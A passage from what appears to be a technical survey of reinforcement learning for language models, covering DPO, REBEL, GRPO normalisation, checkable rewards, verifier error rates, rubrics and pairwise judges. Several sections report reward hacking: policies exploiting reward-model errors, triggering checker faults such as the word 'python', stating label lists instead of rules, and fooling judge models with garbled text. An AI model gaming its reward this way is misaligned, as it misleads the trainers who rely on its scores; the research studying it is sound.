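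Wu and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt can change PPO's updates, even though it leaves all preferences unchanged and training starts from the same value network. The constant affects later tokens more, because PPO shrinks the reward by a factor λ at each step back from the last token. With λ at 0.95, a token 50 places from the end receives about 8% of the constant.

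### Deriving a pairwise gradient

Wu and colleagues show that a policy gradient can use differences between responses without changing what it maximises. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y and r(y) its reward. ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity increases fastest.

1. The average reward is the sum of r(y)π(y) over all responses, so its gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y).
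2. The probabilities always add up to one, so the sum of ∇π(y) is zero. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged.
3. Use the policy's own average reward as the baseline. Writing that average as a sum over a second response, y₂, turns the gradient into a sum over pairs of (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) π(y₂) ∇π(y₁).
4. Since ∇π(y₁) equals π(y₁)∇log π(y₁), this sum is the average of (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ∇log π(y₁) over pairs of responses that the policy writes independently.
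5. It makes no difference which response is called y₁, so swap the labels and take the mean of the two versions.

The result is the average over pairs of

½ ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) ∇log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) )

Training on a pair of responses raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this gap.

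The Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) algorithm takes two features from PPO. It corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the policy wrote the responses, and it uses clipping, which stops an update once the probabilities have changed by a set amount. It needs no value network.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O in 2023 on summarisation and question answering, with models of 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. On question answering, GPT-4 chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57.0% of the time and over the starting model's 69.3% of the time. P3O also achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers tuned the learning rate for PPO and used the same rate for P3O.

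These results favour the algorithm as a whole, but they don't show how much the constant mattered. P3O also drops the value network and treats a response as one action instead of a series of tokens. Either change could have helped even if every reward had been correctly centred.

### How direct preference optimization cancels the constant

P3O still needs a reward model to score its responses. Rafailov and colleagues used the same cancellation to do without one. Their method, DPO, begins with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and works backward:

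1. The best policy for a reward r is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
3. Subtract the reward of response B from that of response A. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, leaving r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π(A|x)/π₀(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x)/π₀(B|x) ).
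4. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that people prefer A to B now depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the two responses.
5. Train the policy to minimise −log P(winner beats loser), averaged over the comparisons that people made.

The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical, because Z(x) has a term for every possible response, which is too many to add up. In effect, the language model serves as its own reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. For each prompt, this formula selects, out of many equivalent rewards, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of equivalent rewards has a policy that represents it in this way, so DPO can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

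Suppose the starting model writes A 2% of the time and B 4% of the time, and people prefer A. If training reverses these figures, the ratio of A to B rises fourfold. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the policy predicts that A wins 53% of the time. For the policy to predict 73%, the ratio would have to rise about 22,000-fold.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is weighted by the probability the policy assigns to the loser being preferred, so it is larger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The weight is ½ for every pair at the start and falls to 0.1 once the policy predicts the winner with 90% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

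Training on the difference between A and B does not determine how probable each becomes. In the example, the ratio of A to B also rises fourfold if A falls from 2% to 1% and B falls from 4% to 0.5%. DPO's loss for the pair is the same as before, but the preferred response is now less likely, and 4.5% of the probability has moved to responses that nobody judged. If the data covered every possible response, the comparisons would determine where that probability should go. With one pair for each prompt, where it goes depends on how the network generalises.

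### Matching the size of the difference

DPO uses data on which response won but not by how much. If a reward model is available, the difference between its scores for two responses estimates that margin, and Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) train the policy to match it in *REBEL*.

In each round, REBEL draws two responses to each prompt, y and y′, and scores both. It then adjusts the new policy π to minimise

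( (1/η) · [ log( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/π_old(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] )²

averaged over the pairs. Here π_old is the policy at the start of the round, and η sets how far the policy may move, much as 1/β does in DPO. This is an ordinary regression problem, in which the change in the two responses' relative probability has to predict the difference between their rewards. With η at 1, a gap of 0.2 tells the policy to raise the ratio of the better response to the worse one by 22%, and a gap of 3 tells it to raise the ratio 20-fold. DPO would receive the same label, a win, in both cases.

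Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression is accurate, the policy will be good. After T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen rival by no more than the order of

√(1/T) + √(C · e)

where e is the average squared error of the regression. C measures how well the sampled responses cover what the rival would write. If the rival writes some response 100 times as often as REBEL's sampling does, C is at least 100. A squared error of 0.0001 then adds 0.1 to the bound, up to a constant factor.

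Researchers tested REBEL by having models summarise Reddit posts and asking GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries written by people. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary, for two model sizes.

| Method | What it uses | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Which of two scores is higher | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | Each score, with a value network | 51.7% | 67.4% |
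| REBEL | The difference between two scores | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative because it and REBEL sampled responses in the same way and used the same kind of reward model. They differed mainly in whether the loss used the size of the reward gap between responses, and using it added seven or eight points. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller, and REBEL had also moved slightly further from the starting model.

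A later test compared REBEL and DPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method on the same pairs, each containing the best and worst of five responses. REBEL scored 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark that corrects for length, and DPO scored 44.9%. On Arena-Hard, they scored 34.5 and 34.0. The size of the reward gap between responses probably mattered less here because choosing the best and worst of five had already removed most pairs with similar rewards.

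### How GRPO uses absolute rewards

The arbitrary constant is a problem with learned rewards. A checkable reward has a meaningful zero, since 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one, but one of the most widely used algorithms for training on such rewards does not use the zero either.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to save the memory and computation that a value network needs. The language model writes a group of responses to each question, 64 in the original experiments, and the advantage of each response is

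( its reward − the group's average reward ) / the group's standard deviation

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10 give the same advantages, and so do rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0. DeepSeek's researchers thought this relative scoring suited reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. Their first experiments used such a model.

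When GRPO samples two responses per group, it uses only which one scored higher. The better response gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards are 10 and 9 or 10 and 0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO then uses the same information as Nash learning, a method that trains on preferences without assuming a reward.

For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for groups of any size. If k of G responses are correct, it is

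( √(k(G − k)) / G ) × ( average direction of the correct responses − average direction of the incorrect ones )

where the direction of a response is the gradient of its log-probability. (They leave out clipping and the KL penalty.) GRPO is therefore comparing the correct responses with the incorrect ones. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four responses are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when all or none are.

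A group of answers that are all right or all wrong therefore gives no training signal, even though the program has checked every answer. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers will be all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had attempted 64 times. On average, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%, because the model had solved some problems every time and others never.

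The reward has no effect in a group without a useful comparison, but *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO's KL penalty still applies and can pull the policy back toward its reference model.

### What a good baseline already removes

Defenders of ordinary policy gradients can reply that the constant was never a real obstacle, because step 2 of Wu and colleagues' own derivation shows that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that the term β log Z(x) does not affect the best policy, but that without it the gradient can vary so much from sample to sample that learning becomes unstable.

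The first example shows how much the constant can add to the noise. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of writing the better response instead of the worse one, and currently writes each half the time. With no baseline, a sample of the better response to the first prompt changes the parameter by 10 × ½ = 5, and a sample of the worse response changes it by 9 × (−½) = −4.5. On the second prompt, the two changes are 0.5 and 0. The average change is 0.25 on both prompts, but reducing the typical error in that average to 0.25 takes about 360 samples from the first prompt and only one from the second. With the correct baseline, every sample from either prompt gives exactly 0.25.

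A trainer can get a good baseline without a value network. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as the baseline for each response. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. A constant added to every reward cancels within each group, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for it to average out over many groups. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the average of the whole group, as GRPO does before dividing by the standard deviation, gives the same advantages multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. In this example, they become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

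With two responses, the leave-one-out advantages are r(y₁) − r(y₂) and r(y₂) − r(y₁), and the update is exactly Wu and colleagues' pairwise gradient. An algorithm that uses only differences can therefore be the same as one that uses absolute rewards with a good baseline. Different algorithms of the two kinds can also produce similar results. For summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues list win rates of 78.1% for REBEL, 77.9% for RLOO with four responses and 77.6% for PPO, though they took the last two figures from other papers. RLOO with two responses scored 74.2%, so using more responses per group improved its win rate.

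The objection still partly applies to PPO with a value network. The network has to learn a separate constant for each prompt, and until it does, the constant adds noise. The reply also depends on PPO's update being proportional to the advantage, and clipping breaks that proportionality. PPO limits how far the probability of a response can rise when its advantage is positive, and how far it can fall when its advantage is negative. A constant that turns a negative advantage positive changes which limit applies, so its effect may not average out.

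This argument supports subtracting a baseline but not dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing also removes the scale of the differences, which P3O and REBEL keep.

### What group normalisation discards

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives small differences the same weight as large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend products or other items, examines fractional rewards. If seven responses in a group earn 0.50 and one earns 0.51, that one gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. When the rewards are estimates based on a few people's choices, such a gap may be due to chance, but normalisation still gives it full weight. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts avoids this, because a group with tiny differences then has a small effect.

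Extreme rewards cause the opposite problem, as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) explains. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an error turns the 3 into 100, the advantages become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. Normalisation limits the influence of the faulty score, but the other three responses now receive almost the same negative advantage.

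Normalisation also changes how much each prompt counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that the standard deviation is smallest on very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives these questions extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out this division, along with a division by response length that had favoured long wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the influence of a group of eight responses with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of that of an evenly split group.

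Bay and Yearick show that, in large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of this function is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a small improvement on a very hard problem raises GRPO's objective more than twice as much as the same improvement on a medium one. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not help or harm another, whereas in a real language model it can.

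The effect was modest in the real training runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analysed. Among groups with mixed results, the division multiplied rewards by an average of 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%.

Giving hard problems extra weight can help, but it can also reinforce lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) observes that a model sometimes reaches a correct answer by luck. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. GRPO therefore reinforces correct answers most strongly on the problems where they are most likely to be lucky guesses. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also helped in one test with graded rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026)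 trained a Llama model to express uncertainty accurately, and scores rose by 0.06 on average without the division.

Since every response in a group is scored against the same average and standard deviation, changing the reward for one kind of answer also changes the advantages of the others. *TIAR* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer. Suppose a group has one correct answer worth 1, one wrong answer worth −1 and two refusals worth 0. The correct answer's advantage is 1.41. If the trainer raises the reward for refusing to 0.5 because the question is hard, that advantage falls to 1.00, although the trainer meant to change only the incentive to refuse. In the paper's test, a similar change lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

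Some systems discard groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and sample more prompts to replace them. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, does this. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that discarding these groups biases the estimated advantages in the remaining ones.

The bias is easiest to see with groups of two and a leave-one-out baseline. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 if the other answer is wrong and 0 if the other is also right. On a problem the model solves 95% of the time, a correct answer's advantage averages 0.05, which is the true advantage. Discarding unanimous groups removes all the zeros, so every remaining correct answer has an advantage of 1. The paper shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the bias but does not remove it.

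Trainers have also tried to get a signal from groups in which every answer is correct. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial responses with a reward of 0, which act as a fixed standard that the real responses could not supply. In a group of eight correct answers, adding one artificial response gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. Adding more increases the advantage further, but the paper found that larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

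The lack of a fixed standard can also make GRPO reinforce wrong answers. *CoRPO* (2025) considers rewards that give partial credit, such as scores from a judge model, where any score below zero means failure. If four failed answers score −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would get among three wrong ones. This is common early in training and on difficult tasks, when most answers fail. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that when the reward combines correctness with other qualities, a correct answer can get a negative advantage, so that training makes it less likely.

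## The case for the true reward where answers can be checked

DeepSeek's first experiments with GRPO used a learned reward model to score answers to mathematics problems. A year later, the company trained a much stronger model without one, using a program to check each final answer against the known solution. Proponents of this approach see comparisons as a substitute for a reward that nobody can measure, and think trainers should drop them once a program can compute success.

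The dueling-bandit argument assumes that rewards are hard to measure, so it doesn't rule out using the true reward where answers can be checked. It also assumes that comparing is easy, which may not hold in mathematics, since a person who can't solve an olympiad problem may not be able to tell which of two solutions is right. If both are wrong, the person still has to pick a winner. A program that has the answer can check solutions that few people could judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) therefore predicts that reinforcement learning will take machines past human ability on tasks that a program can evaluate, however hard those tasks are for people.

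### How a program checks an answer

For mathematics, the trainer instructs the model to put its final answer in a marked box. A checking program extracts this answer, standardises the notation and tests whether it equals the reference answer. Simple programs compare the text or allow a small numerical error. More elaborate ones use algebra software to test whether expressions such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal. The reasoning above the box does not affect the reward.

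For code, the reward comes from running the model's solution on a set of inputs and checking the outputs. Good tests are hard to get. DeepSeek's researchers collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. They discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, then chose from the rest tests that incorrect submissions failed.

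A proof has no final answer to match, and DeepSeek's researchers left proofs out of their training data because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof by testing whether each step follows from the ones before. But it only works on proofs written in its own formal language, so someone first has to translate the problem into that language.

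### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe with public code and data, trains a language model first to imitate example responses, then on preferences, and finally on checkable rewards, which supplement the preferences. DeepSeek skipped the first two stages when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a model that had only learned to continue text and applied GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing the reasoning in the required markers.

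At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses, or 20 times as many as in one InstructGPT run. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. When its answers were chosen by majority vote over several attempts, it scored 86.7%. The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Memorised problems are unlikely to explain the gain, because the model scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after its training text's cutoff date.

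DeepSeek's researchers give two reasons for avoiding learned rewards in mathematics, code and logic. They had observed that in long training runs, reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also take computing power and complicate the process. In their published example of hacking, the scores from a reward model for helpfulness rose during training while the language model got worse at competitive programming. That reward model had learned from comparisons on other kinds of question, so the example doesn't show how one trained on comparisons of mathematics answers would have done.

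R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added example responses to the training and brought back learned rewards for general prompts. They trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, which another DeepSeek model had compared four times each, and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 therefore used checkable rewards for reasoning, relative feedback for helpfulness and absolute feedback for safety. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the researchers used the learned rewards only in the final 400 because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

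| | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, checkable rewards only | 77.9% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| R1 before its last stage | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The checks had already produced nearly all the mathematical ability, but they had improved scores on the two instruction-following benchmarks much less. Most of the remaining gains came from example responses and the last stage. Since that stage mixed several rewards, the table can't show how much of the final gain came from comparisons.

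Gupta and Joshi report in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) that most open reasoning models relied on checkable rewards by October 2026. Trainers have also continued to combine different kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric scores for open questions worked better than either alone.

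### How often the checks are wrong

A checkable reward is the true reward only if the program tests exactly what the trainer wants. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a guess could earn the full reward up to a quarter of the time. If the trainer wants sound reasoning, the reward for a lucky guess is wrong.

Checks also make mistakes about the final answer itself. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs for matching mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. For example, they could fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The problem grew as the models being checked got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, one of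 the programs accepted only 47% of correct answers.

*TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors to ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in its audit were correct. In another audit they review, four configurations of common matching programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong solutions, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests in a coding benchmark 80-fold and found that pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In another, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on real software bugs, and it found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Stricter tests do not always help. When language models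 wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the correct patch.

Lean reliably checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose a careless translation turns a problem into a claim about whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them is true and easy to prove. Gupta and Joshi report 4,833 findings from an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems. The findings include statements that are empty in this way and others that cannot be proved.

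### Why some errors matter more than others

Error rates alone do not determine how much damage a checker does. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a, so the gap between them is

1 − a − b

Algorithms that train only on differences between responses ignore a constant bonus for wrong answers, just as they ignore the arbitrary constant in a learned reward. They use only the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The table gives this gap for two checkers that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

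| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

If the errors are random, a smaller gap mostly slows learning. The model should still improve while the gap is above zero, stop improving at zero, and learn to favour wrong answers below it. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested this by reversing the reward on a fixed share of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the gap is 0.2, but a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% when every reward was correct and learned nothing when half were reversed.

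Other models may tolerate less noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30% of questions, where the gap is still 0.4. Results from Qwen models can also be misleading. In separate work, a Qwen model trained specially for mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from rewards assigned at random, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The failure with half the questions reversed suggests that the reward did matter in Lv and colleagues' experiment, but the 40% figure is not a general guide to how much noise training can tolerate.

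Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the checker instead wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because exploiting it earned too little extra reward.

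Real checkers have faults of this kind. Suppose a model sees descriptions of ten trains and their directions, and must state the rule that decides which go east. The rule might be that eastbound trains have a red carriage. The model could instead answer that trains 1, 4, 5 and 9 go east, which labels every train correctly but states no rule. A checker that tests only the labels accepts both answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found such shortcuts in models trained on checkable rewards, including GPT-5, but not in models trained without those rewards, such as GPT-4o. One model took shortcuts on as many as 74% of hard tasks.

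The same paper describes a stricter checker that also tests the answer on a logically equivalent version of the task. If the new version renames the trains, a rule about red carriages still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. Training with the label check produced the shortcuts, and training with the stricter check eliminated them. In this case the trainer could fix the reward by making the check stricter, without going back to comparisons.

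A weak test suite does less damage if the policy can't find the weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on a coding benchmark whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

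Replacing a rigid program with a language model can exchange harmless errors for dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers that the matching program rejected. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. They then trained the second checker further, which made it better at recognising correct answers on a fixed set of examples. But in reinforcement learning the policy learned to fool it, and the best result fell to 55.6%. Other checkers that wrote out their reasoning were also easy to fool, for example with garbled text, while one that gave only a verdict was much harder to fool. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a checker will be when its verdicts are used to train a policy.

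### Tasks without a reference answer

No program can determine whether a poem is moving or a research idea is worth pursuing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Checkable rewards are a plausible cause of this gap, but the essay doesn't isolate their effect. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, which could make them harder whatever reward the trainer used.

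*DeepSeek-R1* calls training on such tasks an open challenge. Researchers have since tried to make up for the missing checker mainly by having a judge model score each response against explicit criteria or compare responses with each other.

### Scoring against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replace the single check with a list of 7 to 20 criteria written for each prompt. A language model writes the list from a reference answer and marks each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

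(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important items 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one item of each kind, and the essential one is to advise emergency care. A response that misses only the important item scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, while one that misses only the emergency advice scores 0.66. Whether a gap of 0.10 is large enough depends on weights that the researchers chose by hand. In their experiments, showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10 worked better.

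A checkable reward is a rubric with a single item that a program can test. Gunjal and colleagues prefer rubrics to reward models fitted to comparisons because those models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. Their experiments, however, compare rubrics with plain ratings, which are also absolute feedback. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions and tested on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations.

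| What guided the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using the reference to write the rubric added roughly four points. HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. The best rubric method beat plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without that bias.

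Rubrics can fail even when the judge applies them correctly. In one medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that responses had not met. Mistakes rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited items during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judge models compared responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, even though the policy had become better at meeting the criteria. Comparisons could reveal this problem because they did not depend on anyone listing the right criteria in advance.

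### Comparing responses during training

For creative writing, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use comparisons directly as the training signal in *Writing-Zero*. They argue that judgments of writing quality are inherently relative, and cite a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts. They also say that reward models that score single responses encourage long answers full of self-praise.

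Their judge model reads two responses, writes criteria suited to that pair, criticises both and gives each a score from 0 to 10. It learned to do this from a checkable reward of its own, based on whether it gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. Training the writing model then works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it.
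3. Each response that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and each one that doesn't gets −1.
4. If the results are too one-sided, the algorithm discards the prompt.

With 16 responses, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. If the reference is the third best, only two responses beat it and the algorithm discards the prompt. Jia and colleagues draw a new reference each time because the model's responses would soon surpass a fixed one. The method doesn't record the margin of each win or loss, although the judge's scores would provide it.

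They compared the judge with a reward model that scores responses singly, training the same base model with each.

| | Reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| In-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |

The policy trained with the reward model scored higher on WritingBench, but Jia and colleagues discount that result because some of its responses had degenerated into gibberish, which the benchmark did not penalise. Their own test isn't neutral either, because it uses another reward model that scores responses one at a time, although they report that its scores agree well with human judgment. In a human evaluation of models trained from a stronger base model, people preferred the judge-trained model's response 28 times and the other's 18 times,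 with 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also changes more than the form of the feedback. The pairwise judge writes a critique before it decides, and the reward model does not, so the critique may account for some of the gain. Greater accuracy can't explain it, because on a test of creative writing the judge picked the response that people preferred 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model.

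### Tournaments between agents

*ArenaRL* (2026) extends pairwise judging to agents, which take many steps and use tools such as search engines before they answer. The judge compares two whole attempts at a task, both the steps and the final answer. *ArenaFlow* (2026) does the same to avoid "discrimination collapse", in which a judge scoring attempts one at a time fails to tell them apart. If eight attempts all get 7 out of 10, the group gives no training signal.

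ArenaFlow ranks the attempts with a knockout tournament. The judge first compares them with an anchor, an attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. The results set the seeding, so that strong attempts do not meet in the opening rounds. For 16 attempts, the seeding and the knockout take about 30 comparisons. The algorithm then turns each final rank into a reward,

1 − rank / (N − 1)

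where N is the number of attempts and the best has rank 0. With eight attempts, the winner gets 1, the runner-up 0.86 and the last 0. ArenaFlow then normalises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does.

Every group of eight gets this same set of rewards, so there is always a training signal. But the winner always gets the same advantage, 1.53, even if it won narrowly or was only the least bad of eight failures. If the judge can't tell the attempts apart, the tournament still produces a full ranking, and training reinforces the judge's guesses.

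### Comparisons in place of known answers

Tasks that allow both comparisons and answer checks make it easiest to test how well comparisons can replace checks. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, did this for a simpler problem, improving the instructions given to a language model instead of training the model. Their method tries two sets of instructions, has a judge model compare the results, and rewrites the losing set using the judge's comments. They ran it on nine reasoning tasks, with and without giving the judge the correct answers.

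On six of the nine tasks, the method did nearly as well without the answers. The judge was GPT-5 and the model answering the questions was GPT-4o, so the judge could often have worked out the right answer itself. A company training its strongest model has no stronger model to use as the judge.

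## Whether comparing is more reliable and cheaper than scoring

Supporters of comparisons and supporters of scores disagree most about whether people judge more accurately, and faster, when they compare two things than when they score one. Settling this takes experiments in which people, or the judge models that often replace them, do both tasks. Click experiments can't settle it because search users don't give ratings, and the variance calculation can't because it assumed that people make errors of the same size in both tasks.

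### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they paid 100 workers 20 cents each to judge quantities, such as the distance between two cities. They randomly assigned each worker either to type a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the larger one. To compare the two formats, they converted the typed numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

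| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
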